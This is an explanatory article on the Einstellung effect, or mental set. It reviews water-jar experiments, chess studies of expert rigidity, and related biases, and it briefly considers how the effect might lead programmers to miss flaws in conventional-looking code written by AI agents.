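# The Einstellung effect in chess experts, problem solvers and programmers

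## What the Einstellung effect is

Suppose someone has three unmarked jars, which hold 15, 39 and 3 litres, and must measure out 18 litres. The short way is to fill the first and third jars and combine them (15 + 3 = 18). A person who has just solved a run of puzzles by filling the second jar, then using it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, tends to do the same here (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18). This also works but takes more pouring. In the experiments that made the puzzle famous, most people with that practice never spotted the short way.

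The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better or a correct one. *Einstellung* is German for an attitude or a setting (of a dial, for example), and English-speaking psychologists often write "mental set" for the same thing. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, attribute the harm to earlier exposure to similar problems, in the laboratory or before it. This exposure triggers a familiar but inappropriate solution, and the solver stops considering others. They call the idea counterintuitive at first glance, since experience also makes experts better than beginners.

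The Einstellung effect could also matter outside puzzles. Programmers now review code written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools to edit files and run code, for example. If the code follows a pattern the reviewer has seen many times, the reviewer may recognise it and stop thinking. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question, and most of the evidence on the Einstellung effect comes from people who were solving problems themselves.

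### From musical clefs to water jars

The word "Einstellung" did not imply error when it entered psychology. In the mid-1890s the physiologist Johannes von Kries, in *Über die Natur gewisser mit den psychischen Vorgängen verknüpfter Gehirnzustände* ("On the nature of certain brain states connected with mental processes"), asked how a musician reads notes. A mark on the middle line of the staff means D under a bass clef and B under a treble clef. The player glances at the clef once, then reads every note correctly without thinking about the clef again. Von Kries concluded that the glance changes some state of the brain outside consciousness. He compared this state to the position of railway points and called it an Einstellung. He also recalled a children's game in which "bend" meant stretch your arms and "stretch" meant bend them. The players could follow these rules only with great effort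 and kept slipping back into the usual meanings.

Accounts of mental set often begin with Henry Watt, a Scot who took his doctorate at Würzburg. The Würzburg school was a group of psychologists around Oswald Külpe who gave people small thinking tasks and had them report what went through their minds. Humphrey (1951), in *Thinking*, describes how Watt showed six subjects printed words on cards, in more than three thousand trials. They had to answer under a fixed instruction: name the class that the thing belongs to, an example of it, a part of it, or a whole that contains it. Wendt (2020), in *The Problem of the Task*, gives the example of the word "apple". Someone who has to name a broader concept will probably answer "fruit", while someone who has to name a whole is more likely to picture a tree. The word alone therefore could not explain the answer. Watt also found that the instruction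 influenced subjects without their noticing, and that they became aware of it again mainly when their thinking ran into trouble. In Humphrey's account, Watt called this factor *Aufgabe*, or task; Einstellung was a looser term in the German laboratories of the time, close to the English "set".

Another Würzburg psychologist, Narziss Ach, tested the idea by setting habit against intention. Eder and Dignath (2021) describe his method in *Associations do not energize behavior*. People first learned lists or pairs of nonsense syllables over several days, until one syllable called up the next. Then Ach asked them to do something else with each syllable, such as finding a rhyme for it, and measured the delays and errors that the old habit caused. Kurt Lewin later tried a version of this and at first found no interference, even after as many as 300 learning trials per syllable. He found it with only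 eight practice trials per task once he arranged the practice so that people settled into a single way of handling a whole list. Lewin concluded that repetition alone does not make a habit intrude, and that the person must also be ready to go on in the same way. A run of similar puzzles plausibly produces that readiness.

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, gave the word its present, critical sense. He was an assistant to Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which held that good thinking grasps the structure of a problem as a whole. Luchins published his water-jar studies in 1942 as *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. In 1950, he and Edith Luchins described Einstellung as "a special kind of mental set". They were concerned with what happens when "the habit masters the individual". Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, reprints the passage.

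### The logic of the experiments

Most later studies use the reasoning behind the water jar task, even when they use other tasks. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) describes the three types of problem that the design needs. If the jars are A, B and C, the experimenter wants to make the method B − A − 2C habitual.

| Type of problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | Habitual method | Short method |
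|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set problem | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | none |
| Two-solution (critical) problem | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| One-solution (extinction) problem | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, wrong | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Set problems come first and build the habit of using one method, because no simpler method solves them. A two-solution problem then tests whether solvers keep using that method when a better one is available. A one-solution problem looks similar, but the habitual method fails on it, so it tests whether the habit prevents solvers from finding the other method at all.

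A control group gets the test problems without the practice, to rule out the possibility that people overlook 28 − 3 simply because such puzzles are confusing. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 95 per cent of the students who had skipped the practice solved the one-solution problem. Ellis and Reingold note that in the water-jar studies generally, many solvers with the habit declare the problem unsolvable, while newcomers find the answer quickly. The difficulty must therefore come from the practice.

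Someone who gives the long answer to a two-solution problem may have failed to see the short one, or may have seen that the old method still worked and not looked further. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* gives some support to the second explanation. In a computer task that pitted a learned strategy against a direct one, people kept to the learned strategy because of how they understood the problem and because they were unwilling to explore, not because they were unable to detect the alternative, the paper concludes. One-solution problems are better for separating the two explanations, since a solver whose method has failed has every reason to look for another.

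The habit can also form outside the laboratory. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a short-term set, which a person acquires by repeating one solution, from a long-term set, which rests on knowledge of a field. Chess players bring a long-term set to experiments. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes studies in which most experts found a well-known five-move checkmate but missed a rarer three-move one. Programmers also bring a long-term set, which an experimenter cannot easily remove.

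To get round this, an experiment can hold the problem fixed and change how familiar it looks, as Ellis and Reingold did with anagrams. Sixty students saw three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them, and had to make a five-letter word from the middle three and two of the others. Sometimes the middle letters spelled a word, and sometimes the same letters were in a meaningless order. Correct solutions took 15.3 seconds on average when the middle letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when they did not. The share of problems solved was similar (51.7 against 53.8 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). The effect on speed is small, but differences between the anagrams cannot explain it, because each anagram served as its own control. An experiment on code could follow the same plan.

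### Neighbouring biases

The Einstellung effect is easy to confuse with other biases that leave a person stuck on a poor answer. Functional fixedness, for example, concerns objects. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall, and they overlook that a box could serve as a shelf because they see it used as a container. The Einstellung effect concerns methods, which need not involve objects.

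Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that favours what one already believes. It requires a belief to protect, whereas a water-jar solver has no stake in the formula B − A − 2C and may never have compared it with any alternative. Anchoring occurs when a first number shifts a later estimate towards it, as when a high asking price raises a buyer's estimate of a house's value. The number can be arbitrary, and the effect doesn't depend on practice or expertise.

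Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and it is the hardest of these to distinguish from the Einstellung effect when the work comes from an agent. A reviewer might approve a change because it looks like familiar code, or because the tool is usually right. Showing the same code under a colleague's name could help separate the two, since this should reduce or eliminate automation bias but not fixation (being stuck on one idea or approach) on the familiar pattern. In ordinary work, both may lead the reviewer to approve the change, and an observer who sees only the approval can't tell which one caused the mistake.

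### Missing a better solution and missing a flaw

An agent usually provides three things to check. Before it starts, it may write a plan that lists the steps in ordinary language. Afterwards, it provides a code change, which the programmer sees as deleted and added lines, and a summary of a few sentences on what it changed and which tests it ran. A reviewer can make two quite different kinds of mistake with any of these.

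Suppose an online shop sometimes records the same order twice and asks an agent to fix this. The agent plans to check whether each order already exists before saving it, and to skip it if so. This is conventional code, meaning that it follows a pattern common in its field, whether or not it is correct. A less obvious remedy is a single database rule that rejects any second order with the same number.

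If the shop's software handles one order at a time, looking before saving works. The database rule would still be shorter and harder to break, so a reviewer who approves the change without thinking of the rule has missed a better solution. If the software handles many orders at once, two copies of the program can look at the same moment, find nothing, and both save. The change is then wrong, and a reviewer who approves it has missed a flaw. The summary may still be correct that all tests passed, if the tests send in one order at a time. The reviewer may see the same thing on the screen in both cases.

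Missing a flaw does far more harm than missing a better solution. Someone who misses a better solution still has a working program, and may even have acted sensibly, because looking for improvements takes time and most of them are small. Missing a flaw can't be justified this way, and the flaw stays in the program until it causes an error, such as charging a customer twice. To find a better solution, a reviewer has to think of an alternative, which a mental set makes hard, but a reviewer can sometimes find a flaw just by testing the proposed solution against its requirements.

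In a 1942 passage quoted in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, Luchins warned against applying a habit both where a better solution exists and where the habit cannot solve the problem at all. His experiments, however, mostly provide evidence about the first case. On a two-solution problem, the familiar answer is correct. On a one-solution problem, it is wrong, but the solver can see this from simple arithmetic, having got 42 litres instead of 25. Programmers can seldom check code that quickly. The people who called one-solution problems unsolvable had presumably noticed that the old method failed, so they were stuck rather than satisfied with a wrong answer, as someone who misses a flaw would be.

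Code reviewers also differ from water-jar solvers in that they get the familiar method from someone else rather than from memory. This might strengthen the fixation, since reviewers see the conventional answer before they have thought about the problem themselves. Or it might weaken it, if people are more suspicious of others' work than of their own. The water-jar experiments can't show which is true. A direct test would put the same flaw into conventional-looking and odd-looking code and give the two versions to comparable reviewers. If reviewers missed the flaw as often in the odd version, familiarity would not explain why they missed it.

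## Water-jar experiments with ordinary problem solvers

The water jar task grew out of unpublished experiments by Zener and Duncker in Berlin between 1925 and 1930, according to Shulman (1951) in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*. They got people used to solving one type of problem in one way, and most then overlooked an obvious, simpler solution to a test problem. Luchins built a standard series of problems on this idea and tried it on people of all ages and levels of schooling. By 1950 he and Edith Luchins had tested about 9,000 people, according to Nihei (2006) in *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* ("Changes over 15 years among students of the same faculty at the same university on the same problem").

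### The problems and the original results

*When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (Sovansky and Ohlsson, 2016) reprints the original series. It begins with an example in which the solver has jars of 29 and 3 litres and must get 20 litres. The solver fills the larger jar and pours off 3 litres three times. Five set problems follow. In the first, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and the target is 100. The solver fills the 127-litre jar, pours from it into the 21-litre jar to leave 106, then pours off 3 litres twice to leave 100. The other four set problems have different numbers but can be solved with the same steps.

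The next two problems each have two solutions. In one, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres, the recipe gives the right 20 litres, but so does 23 − 3. The one-solution problem follows, where the recipe gives 42 litres instead of 25. The series ends with two more two-solution problems, which test whether people return to the long recipe after it has failed.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007), citing a 1959 book by Luchins and Luchins, reports that over 80 per cent of people kept to the long method on the first two-solution problems. It also reports that 64 per cent failed the one-solution problem, compared with only 5 per cent of a control group that had skipped the set problems. Nihei similarly found that 83 per cent used the long method on the two-solution problems after practice, against 0.6 per cent without it. Shulman reports that the long method accounted for 77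 per cent of the answers in one group of college freshmen.

The 64 per cent who failed may include both people who handed in a wrong answer from the old recipe and people who gave up or ran out of time. Only the first group would have missed a flaw, and the figure doesn't show how large that group was.

Later studies have found the one-solution problem easier than Luchins did. In Sovansky and Ohlsson's experiment, which used the original series on paper, roughly six or seven students in ten solved it. All of Crooks and McNeil's students who had done five set problems solved it. A time limit may explain part of the gap. The standard allowance is two and a half minutes per problem, according to Malter's *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, but Crooks and McNeil let students work until they pressed a key to say they had an answer. Luchins's 64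 per cent failure rate is best read as specific to his conditions, since other conditions can give a much lower figure.

Accounts also differ on the last two problems. Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2014), in *Diagrams, Jars, and Matchsticks*, write that Luchins's subjects went back to the long method, whereas Sovansky and Ohlsson write that they switched to the short one. Only some subjects seem to have switched. Among the freshmen, the share of long answers fell only from 77 per cent into the sixties. Of Crooks and McNeil's 81 students, 24 used the short method on both two-solution problems before the one-solution problem, and 44 used it on both problems after.

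Nihei revised the original problems to correct a weakness. The first set problem can be solved without finding the recipe, because filling the 3-litre jar nine times from the big one also leaves 100 litres (127 − 27). One of the two-solution problems has a similar weakness, since its target of 18 litres can also be reached by filling the 3-litre jar six times.

### How much practice it takes

Luchins remarked that one set problem was enough and that further practice made no difference, but he gave no data. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems. The table shows the percentage of each group that used the short method on both two-solution problems, before and after the one-solution problem, and the percentage that solved the one-solution problem.

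| Set problems | Short method on both, before | Short method on both, after | Solved one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 22 | 89 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 38 | 75 |
| 40 | 7 | 29 | 43 |

Crooks and McNeil also scored each student out of five, giving one point for each two-solution problem solved the short way and one for solving the one-solution problem. The average score fell roughly in a straight line as practice increased, and they concluded that Luchins was wrong.

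The results support him better when the columns are read separately. On the first two-solution problems, use of the short method dropped from 76 to 22 per cent after a single set problem, and thirty-nine more took it down only to 7. Nearly everyone solved the one-solution problem after up to ten set problems, and the share fell to 43 per cent only after forty. So one example was enough to make most people miss a better solution, but it took far more practice before many of them got stuck when the old method failed. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the difference between the columns is large.

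The difference is also plausible. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* points out that people are good at changing strategy once they learn that the current one has stopped working. If the strategy still works, it is harder to know whether searching for another is worth the time.

Nihei varied the amount of practice with Japanese science students before Crooks and McNeil, who thought they were the first to do so. In 1988, 69 per cent of the students given no set problems used the short method on both test problems, compared with 43 per cent after two set problems and about 22 per cent after four. The same order appeared in 1989, 1990 and 2003. In 2003 the shares were 43, 6 and 3 per cent.

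Almost all of Luchins's unpractised subjects used the short method, but in Japan, surprisingly, between a third and more than half of the unpractised students did not use it both times. Some long answers evidently come from people who have formed no habit, so an experimenter who counted long answers without a control group would attribute too many of them to the Einstellung effect.

### Recipes and rules of thumb

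People can also practise the same problems and learn different things. One person might memorise "fill the second jar, then take away the first once and the third twice". Another might ask at each step which jar brings the amount closer to the target. The first strategy is faster and less prone to error while the problems stay the same, but it gives no way to find 23 − 3.

Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson, in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, identified the strategies people used and found that those who used specific recipes showed more mental set than those who used general rules of thumb. Because people chose their own strategies, those who preferred recipes may also have differed in other ways.

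A good working memory might make people more inclined to stick with a method they have learned. Sovansky and Ohlsson measured how much 67 students could hold in mind while doing something else. Students with more working memory used the short method less often. The correlation was weak (−0.28, which would account for about 8 per cent of the variation between students), and a direct comparison of the high and low groups found no significant difference. The result still gives some reason to doubt that the Einstellung effect is a sign of low ability.

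### Warning people

Luchins's best-known remedy was to tell people "Don't be blind". More than half of them then found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a web article that cites the 1942 monograph. Fewer than 20 per cent of unwarned people did, so the warning seems to have helped a good deal, but "more than half" is imprecise and second-hand, and a large minority may still have missed the short solution. In the 1950 passage that Psychology Software Tools reprints, Luchins and Edith Luchins judged that the various attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had on the whole been "quite ineffective".

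Telling people about the effect has had mixed results. Lane and Jensen (1993), in *Einstellung*, interrupted some people after the set problems with a message saying that such practice can hide an easy solution. They report that the message helped people solve a problem with only one solution, but each of their three groups had only eight members. Wind (2013), in *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test*, tested two texts with 76 people. One was a definition of the effect and the other was a story whose main character falls victim to it, and neither made a significant difference.

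The reason may be that Wind's participants read about the effect before they had seen any jars, in what looked like a reading test, whereas Lane and Jensen's participants got the message after they had formed the habit and could notice it. Research on creativity is consistent with this. In *How to Guard Against Fixation*, Neroni and Crilly (2021) found that showing people their own vulnerability to fixation works better than a general warning.

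### When the short way is worth finding

Shulman objected to the whole procedure on the grounds that someone who knows the recipe can work out the long answer in a few seconds, and looking for a shorter one would probably take more time than it saved. On this view, many of the long answers are sensible. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, later built a similar model in which people weigh the reward for an answer against the time needed to find it, and it reproduced Luchins's results.

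If the objection is right, people should find more short solutions when these save something they care about. Malter tested this with 104 marketing students, who had to measure out flu vaccine with three unmarked vials. Some had one minute per problem and others the usual two and a half. Some also learned that they had 543 cc of vaccine in total, just enough to fill every order if they always used the most economical solution. The Einstellung effect was 54 per cent under time pressure and 32 per cent with limited vaccine. When students also saw scale drawings of the vials, the effect fell to 17 per cent with limited vaccine but rose to 62 per cent under time pressure. A large part of the effect therefore depends on what people stand to gain by looking for a shorter solution.

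Pouring real water takes effort, which gives people another reason to look for a shorter method. Luchins and Luchins tried real jars in 1950 with little success, which they blamed on attitudes to arithmetic that people had brought with them. Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn had better results in *Einstellung defused* (2011). In two experiments, some people solved the problems on paper and others used actual jars at a sink. According to a later account by Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau, the people at the sink had no pen or paper and had to find each amount by pouring. They learned the long method during the set problems just as the others did, but they were significantly less likely to persist with it afterwards, and more of them solved the one-solution problem.

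Using real jars at a sink reduced Luchins's effect but did not abolish it, so the later account goes too far in concluding that the effect is a by-product of making people do sums on paper. It is also unclear why the jars reduced the effect. Handling them may have helped people see the short solution, or the effort of pouring may have made people want one.

An experiment on rats suggests that saving effort does not fully explain the Einstellung effect. Shulman let ten hungry rats learn a short, direct path to food, then used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When the harness was off and both paths were open, the rats took the zigzag path significantly more often than before, even though the short path would have brought them to the food sooner.

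### A test of rigid personality?

A few people always resist the effect. Luchins devoted a chapter to them and wrote that they "refused to become conditioned" (quoted in Erikson, 2011, *Problem-Solving*). Around 1950, some psychologists treated everyone else's long answers as a sign of a rigid personality. In the studies Shulman reviews, Cowen and Thompson compared performance on the jars with responses to the Rorschach inkblot test and linked rigidity to limited imagination and narrow interests. Meer and Gebhard reported that only people they had classed as insecure could not solve the one-solution problem.

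Luchins thought it was a mistake to use the task as a test of rigidity. He held that the effect comes from special factors in the situation and does not reveal a general tendency of the person. He published an article on this use of the task in 1951, and E. E. Levitt examined the practice at length in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1956.

Some of the best evidence for Luchins's view comes from experiments on stress, which Shulman also describes. Robert Harris had experimenters behave abusively, set people an impossible problem, or tell them that a test had revealed neurotic tendencies. People treated this way took longer than others to solve the one-solution problem, but gave no more long answers on the two-solution problem. Emory Cowen led people to expect bad news about their personality, then praised some of them instead. Those who were praised showed less rigidity than those who got the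 bad news. If the way an experimenter treats people can change their scores, a single score is poor evidence of anyone's lasting character.

Personality may still play some part. Nizharadzei (2011), in *The Einstellung-effect. Theory and experiment*, found a considerably weaker effect in people who mainly seek success than in those who mainly try to avoid failure. But the evidence is inconsistent. Wind found no connection with age, sex, experience of puzzles or people's own ratings of their self-control. Erikson gave people both a water-jar test and Duncker's candle problem, and 60 per cent were either susceptible to both or resistant to both. Erikson considers this a salient connection, but the results of two unrelated yes-or-no tests can easily agree about half the time.

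Researchers still use the task to measure rigidity. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness practice, added an instruction to use the simplest and shortest solution. This ruled out the possibility that participants gave long answers because they thought any correct answer would do.

### A few minutes of practice

These experiments do not measure the effect of expertise, because the participants had too little practice. Sovansky and Ohlsson's students finished the series in 15 to 20 minutes. Even Crooks and McNeil's most practised group had solved only forty problems, and still needed 18 seconds for the last one. Bilalić and colleagues object that such people can hardly count as experts.

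A water-jar solver has learned only one method for solving jar problems. An experienced programmer has used a familiar pattern for years, which could make it much harder to set aside, but also knows other patterns and has probably seen the familiar one fail. Researchers can't tell from forty water-jar problems which of these has the stronger effect, so they had to test people with years of experience in their own field.

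## Chess experiments on experts' choice of move

Chess players have the years of practice that water-jar solvers lack, and researchers can measure their skill using Elo ratings, which are computed from game results. On the scale that Bilalić and colleagues use, the mean is 1500 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is 200. Candidate masters have ratings between 2000 and 2200, masters between 2200 and 2400, international masters between 2400 and 2500, and grandmasters above 2500.

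Researchers can also easily remove a familiar solution from a chess position. Moving one piece can turn a two-solution problem into a one-solution problem by spoiling a well-known winning sequence and leaving a less familiar one intact, while the board looks almost the same.

### Saariluoma's first tests

Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish psychologist, adapted Luchins's design to chess in 1990. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, he first gave 12 players four set problems that they could win with a "smothered mate", a famous finishing sequence. The next problem allowed a smothered mate and also two shorter wins, which ten of the 12 missed. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When the test problem came back, each group found the short win it had just practised but overlooked the other one.

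In a second test, Saariluoma compared two matched groups of six. One group saw positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar better one. They chose the familiar solution 67 per cent of the time and the better one 11 per cent. The other group saw the same positions with one piece shifted so that the familiar solution failed, and their success rate was 69 per cent.

These tests left open how far skill protects a player from the Einstellung effect. Saariluoma had asked players for a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look beyond their first idea. Most of the players were also fairly weak, and only three had a US rating above 2100. The two who did not become fixated were a master and a grandmaster.

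### Five moves or three

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used the smothered mate to test much stronger players. Checkmate, which ends the game, means that the king is under attack and cannot escape. In a smothered mate, White gives up the queen, the strongest piece, to lure a black piece onto the square where the king could have fled. A white knight then attacks the king, which is trapped by its own pieces. Young players learn this trick early and remember it easily.

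In the test position, the smothered mate takes five moves, but a less familiar solution takes three. The shorter solution starts with the same queen move, but then the queen moves close to the king and threatens mate on two squares at once. Black cannot prevent both.

Bilalić and colleagues asked 34 experts to find the shortest way to win, thinking aloud and with no time limit. Those who missed the shortest win, a three-move mate, then saw a version of the position with only one solution. In this version, a black bishop had been moved to guard a square that White's knight needed, so the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the one-solution version.

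| Level | Mean Elo rating | Players | Found the three-move mate, two-solution version (%) | Found it, one-solution version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100 | not needed |
| International master | 2443 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | – | 63 |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | – | 13 |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | – | 0 |

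Every expert who had missed the three-move mate found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible. They were therefore capable of finding it, but the familiar solution had prevented them from seeing it.

The table also gives a rough measure of how much the smothered mate got in the way. International masters did about as well with it available (50 per cent) as Class A players did without it (63 per cent). Masters similarly matched Class B players, and candidate masters matched Class C players. In each pair, the weaker group's mean rating is about 550 to 630 points lower, or about three standard deviations. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet note in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a player has almost no chance of beating someone that much stronger. By the usual Elo formula, the weaker player would score about 3 per cent of the points.

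The figure of three standard deviations is less exact than it sounds. The 50 per cent of international masters were three people, and the 18 per cent of masters were two. Candidate masters and Class C players both scored zero, so their scores don't show how far apart they are in skill. The figure also does not apply to the grandmasters, who all found the short mate.

The rating scale's mean of 1500 and standard deviation of 200 are also only nominal. *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* (Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar, 2025) cites US figures that put a rating of 1100 near the middle of rated players and experts (above 2000) in the 96th percentile. If ratings followed a bell curve with the nominal mean and standard deviation, these would be at about the 2nd and the 99th percentile. It is safer to say that the familiar solution lowered these players'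 performance by about 600 rating points.

In a later experiment, Bilalić and colleagues compared candidate masters only with each other, giving the two versions to two new groups. Everyone given the one-solution version found the three-move mate, but no one given the two-solution version did. The researchers also found that the smothered mate kept distracting players after it had stopped working. Experts who had first struggled with the two-solution version took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution version, while comparable experts who started with it took 37.

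### Ordinary positions, and a familiar move that loses

In a real game, a player who missed the three-move mate could still force a win with the smothered mate. The smothered mate is also unusually memorable. For their second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues therefore chose five positions with more common tactics and asked simply for the best move, with five minutes for each. They tested 36 new experts and the same 24 weaker players as before. The weaker players saw only the one-solution versions of the first four problems.

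The table gives average percentages for those four problems. The last column shows how the weaker players, again rated about 600 points lower, did without the familiar move.

| Experts | Saw the best move first | Found it in the end | Weaker players without the familiar move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters and international masters | 50 | 92 | 91 (Class A) |
| Masters | 25 | 69 | 66 (Class B) |
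| Candidate masters | 9 | 35 | 47 (Class C) |

This experiment used larger groups and more positions than the first, and the familiar move harmed performance about as much. Every expert who missed a best move found it in the version of the position that had only one solution.

The fifth problem was easier, and all the experts solved it even with the familiar move available. The Einstellung effect appeared among the average players instead. Fewer than half of the Class C players found the best move when the familiar one was available, although all of them could find it otherwise. People therefore seem most at risk when the better solution is hard for them but within their reach. Researchers who used only easy problems could wrongly conclude that experts are immune.

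The experts did worst on the third problem, where nobody saw the best move first. Only 75 per cent of the grandmasters and international masters, 67 per cent of the masters and 13 per cent of the candidate masters eventually found it. According to a footnote, the familiar move led to a forced loss. A player who chose it had therefore missed a flaw, and not just a better solution, as with the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues report how many players found the best move but not how many chose the losing one, so we can't tell exactly how often players missed the flaw. The result still suggests that a familiar idea can lead experts to accept something wrong in their own field.

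### A plan rejected a few minutes earlier

A third experiment tested long-term plans instead of short tactical sequences. All 12 players specialised in the opening the positions came from. In the first position, Black's standard plan was to push a certain pawn, and all 12 found it. In the second, one white bishop stood on a different square, which spoiled the plan, and all 12 rightly chose another move. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a white knight had also moved, so the pawn push worked again.

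Four of the five grandmasters found the plan. None of the other seven players did, although they had up to ten minutes. Most of the players considered the pawn push and dismissed it. The best players were not satisfied with the alternatives either, so they went back to the push and noticed what the knight's move had changed.

In this experiment people were stuck on a reason for rejecting a solution, whereas Luchins's subjects were stuck on a solution. A programmer could make the same mistake by rejecting good code because it looks like code that failed last time. But the experiment had no control group that saw only the third position, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from seeing the second position first and how much from the third position being hard.

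### How long the experts looked

In the first two experiments, every player who settled for the familiar solution also looked for a better one while thinking aloud. The median time spent looking was between 7 and 10 seconds in the first experiment, depending on the group, and between 9 and about 22 seconds in the second. Players who found the better solution had spent no longer looking for it than players of the same level who did not find it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the stronger players did not succeed by trying harder.

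That seems right about the difference between players, but short searches may still explain part of the failure. On the one-solution version of the first problem, candidate masters took an average of 120 seconds to find the three-move mate, masters 44 and international masters 23. On the two-solution version, the candidate masters who had already found the smothered mate gave up looking for anything shorter after a median of 8 seconds. Few of them could have found the shorter mate that quickly even without the distraction. The familiar solution may have hidden the better one, but it also gave players a reason to stop looking, and the experiment can't fully separate these two effects. A test that required everyone to search for two more minutes could separate them.

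Other experts did not expect so many players to fail. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions of the first problem to 12 players with a mean rating of 2231 and asked them how many people at each level would find the shorter one. The 12 players predicted that 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find it, but the actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 per cent. One of them said, "You will have to find a harder problem than this". For the second experiment they predicted 97, 89 and 73 per cent, and the actual figures were 92, 69 and 35 per cent.

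The researchers take this as a sign that experts underestimate the Einstellung effect. Hindsight probably contributed, since the 12 players had just seen the answers, and an answer looks easier once you know it. Someone who learns of a bug and then asks how a reviewer could have missed it is in the same position.

### Does expertise protect?

Weaker players had no advantage at any level in the chess experiments. A rating 100 points lower cut the odds of finding the better solution by a factor of 3.67 in the first experiment and 1.82 in the second. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the two-solution problems on several players below candidate master. None found the three-move mate, and on the other problems they did far worse than the candidate masters. Some authors nevertheless take the experiments as proof that expertise makes people rigid. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a paper on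 humility in leaders, cites them in explaining why experts tend to be less flexible than novices, a comparison the results do not support.

The experiments show that a familiar solution can make experts perform far below their own ability, though they may still do better than all weaker players. A fixated master may temporarily play like a Class B player, but a Class B player facing the same position would probably do worse.

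Grandmasters are not immune to the effect. All six found the three-move mate, but the curve that the researchers fitted to the whole group gives an average grandmaster only a 64 per cent chance of finding it. If that estimate is about right, the six successes involved some luck. One grandmaster also failed in the third experiment.

Stronger players may resist the Einstellung effect because they are better at letting go of a first idea, or simply because they have met the better solution more often. Bilalić and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. If strong players had succeeded only because the best move came to mind at once, their advantage should disappear when it didn't. On three problems in the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters who did not see the best move first still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of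 32 for candidate masters. Further evidence comes from the third experiment, in which all the players were specialists who knew the plan.

This does not rule out the second explanation. A move that comes to mind second may still come from memory, and a candidate master who can work out a three-move mate in two minutes does not necessarily know the pattern as well as a grandmaster does. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), a later paper by the same researchers, measured how much such specific knowledge can help. Players solved problems from their own opening about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill, a difference as large as that between a typical candidate master and a typical master.

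Bilalić and colleagues attribute flexibility largely to richer and better organised knowledge, and they write that avoiding inflexibility takes more expertise, not less. If this carries over to programming, reviewers who know the better alternative well would have some protection. Years of experience with other kinds of code might help much less.

### When knowledge does make people worse

Most of the evidence that knowledge can put people at a disadvantage comes from tasks outside their field. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) used word puzzles in which people see three words and must think of a fourth that goes with all of them. Some were designed to mislead baseball fans, who might see "plate" and think of "home" when the answer was something else. People who knew more about baseball did worse on these puzzles.

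Bilalić and colleagues reply that a baseball expert is not an expert in word puzzles, and they make the same objection to other well-known studies. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble than novices with the deeper changes, though they still played better than the novices. Waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass, but a better controlled replication found the opposite.

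These objections limit what we can conclude from such studies about experts at their own work. But the baseball result is still relevant to code review, because programmers often have to judge code in an unfamiliar system that looks like one they know well, and their knowledge could mislead them much as it misled the baseball fans.

### Later chess studies

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports the closest test by another laboratory. Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players up to three minutes to choose White's best move. In the first of four test problems, a familiar attack in the corner seemed to give checkmate, but a black piece prevented it, so the attacking move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose that move.

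As many experts as club players chose the familiar move. The other nine experts all chose one of the two best moves, and the experts' moves were better overall, so the club players who avoided the familiar move had often not found the better one. The experts' mean rating was 2223, close to the level at which Bilalić and colleagues had found strong blocking. The result shows that players of this strength are as likely as weaker ones to settle for a familiar good move, but it is little evidence about grandmasters.

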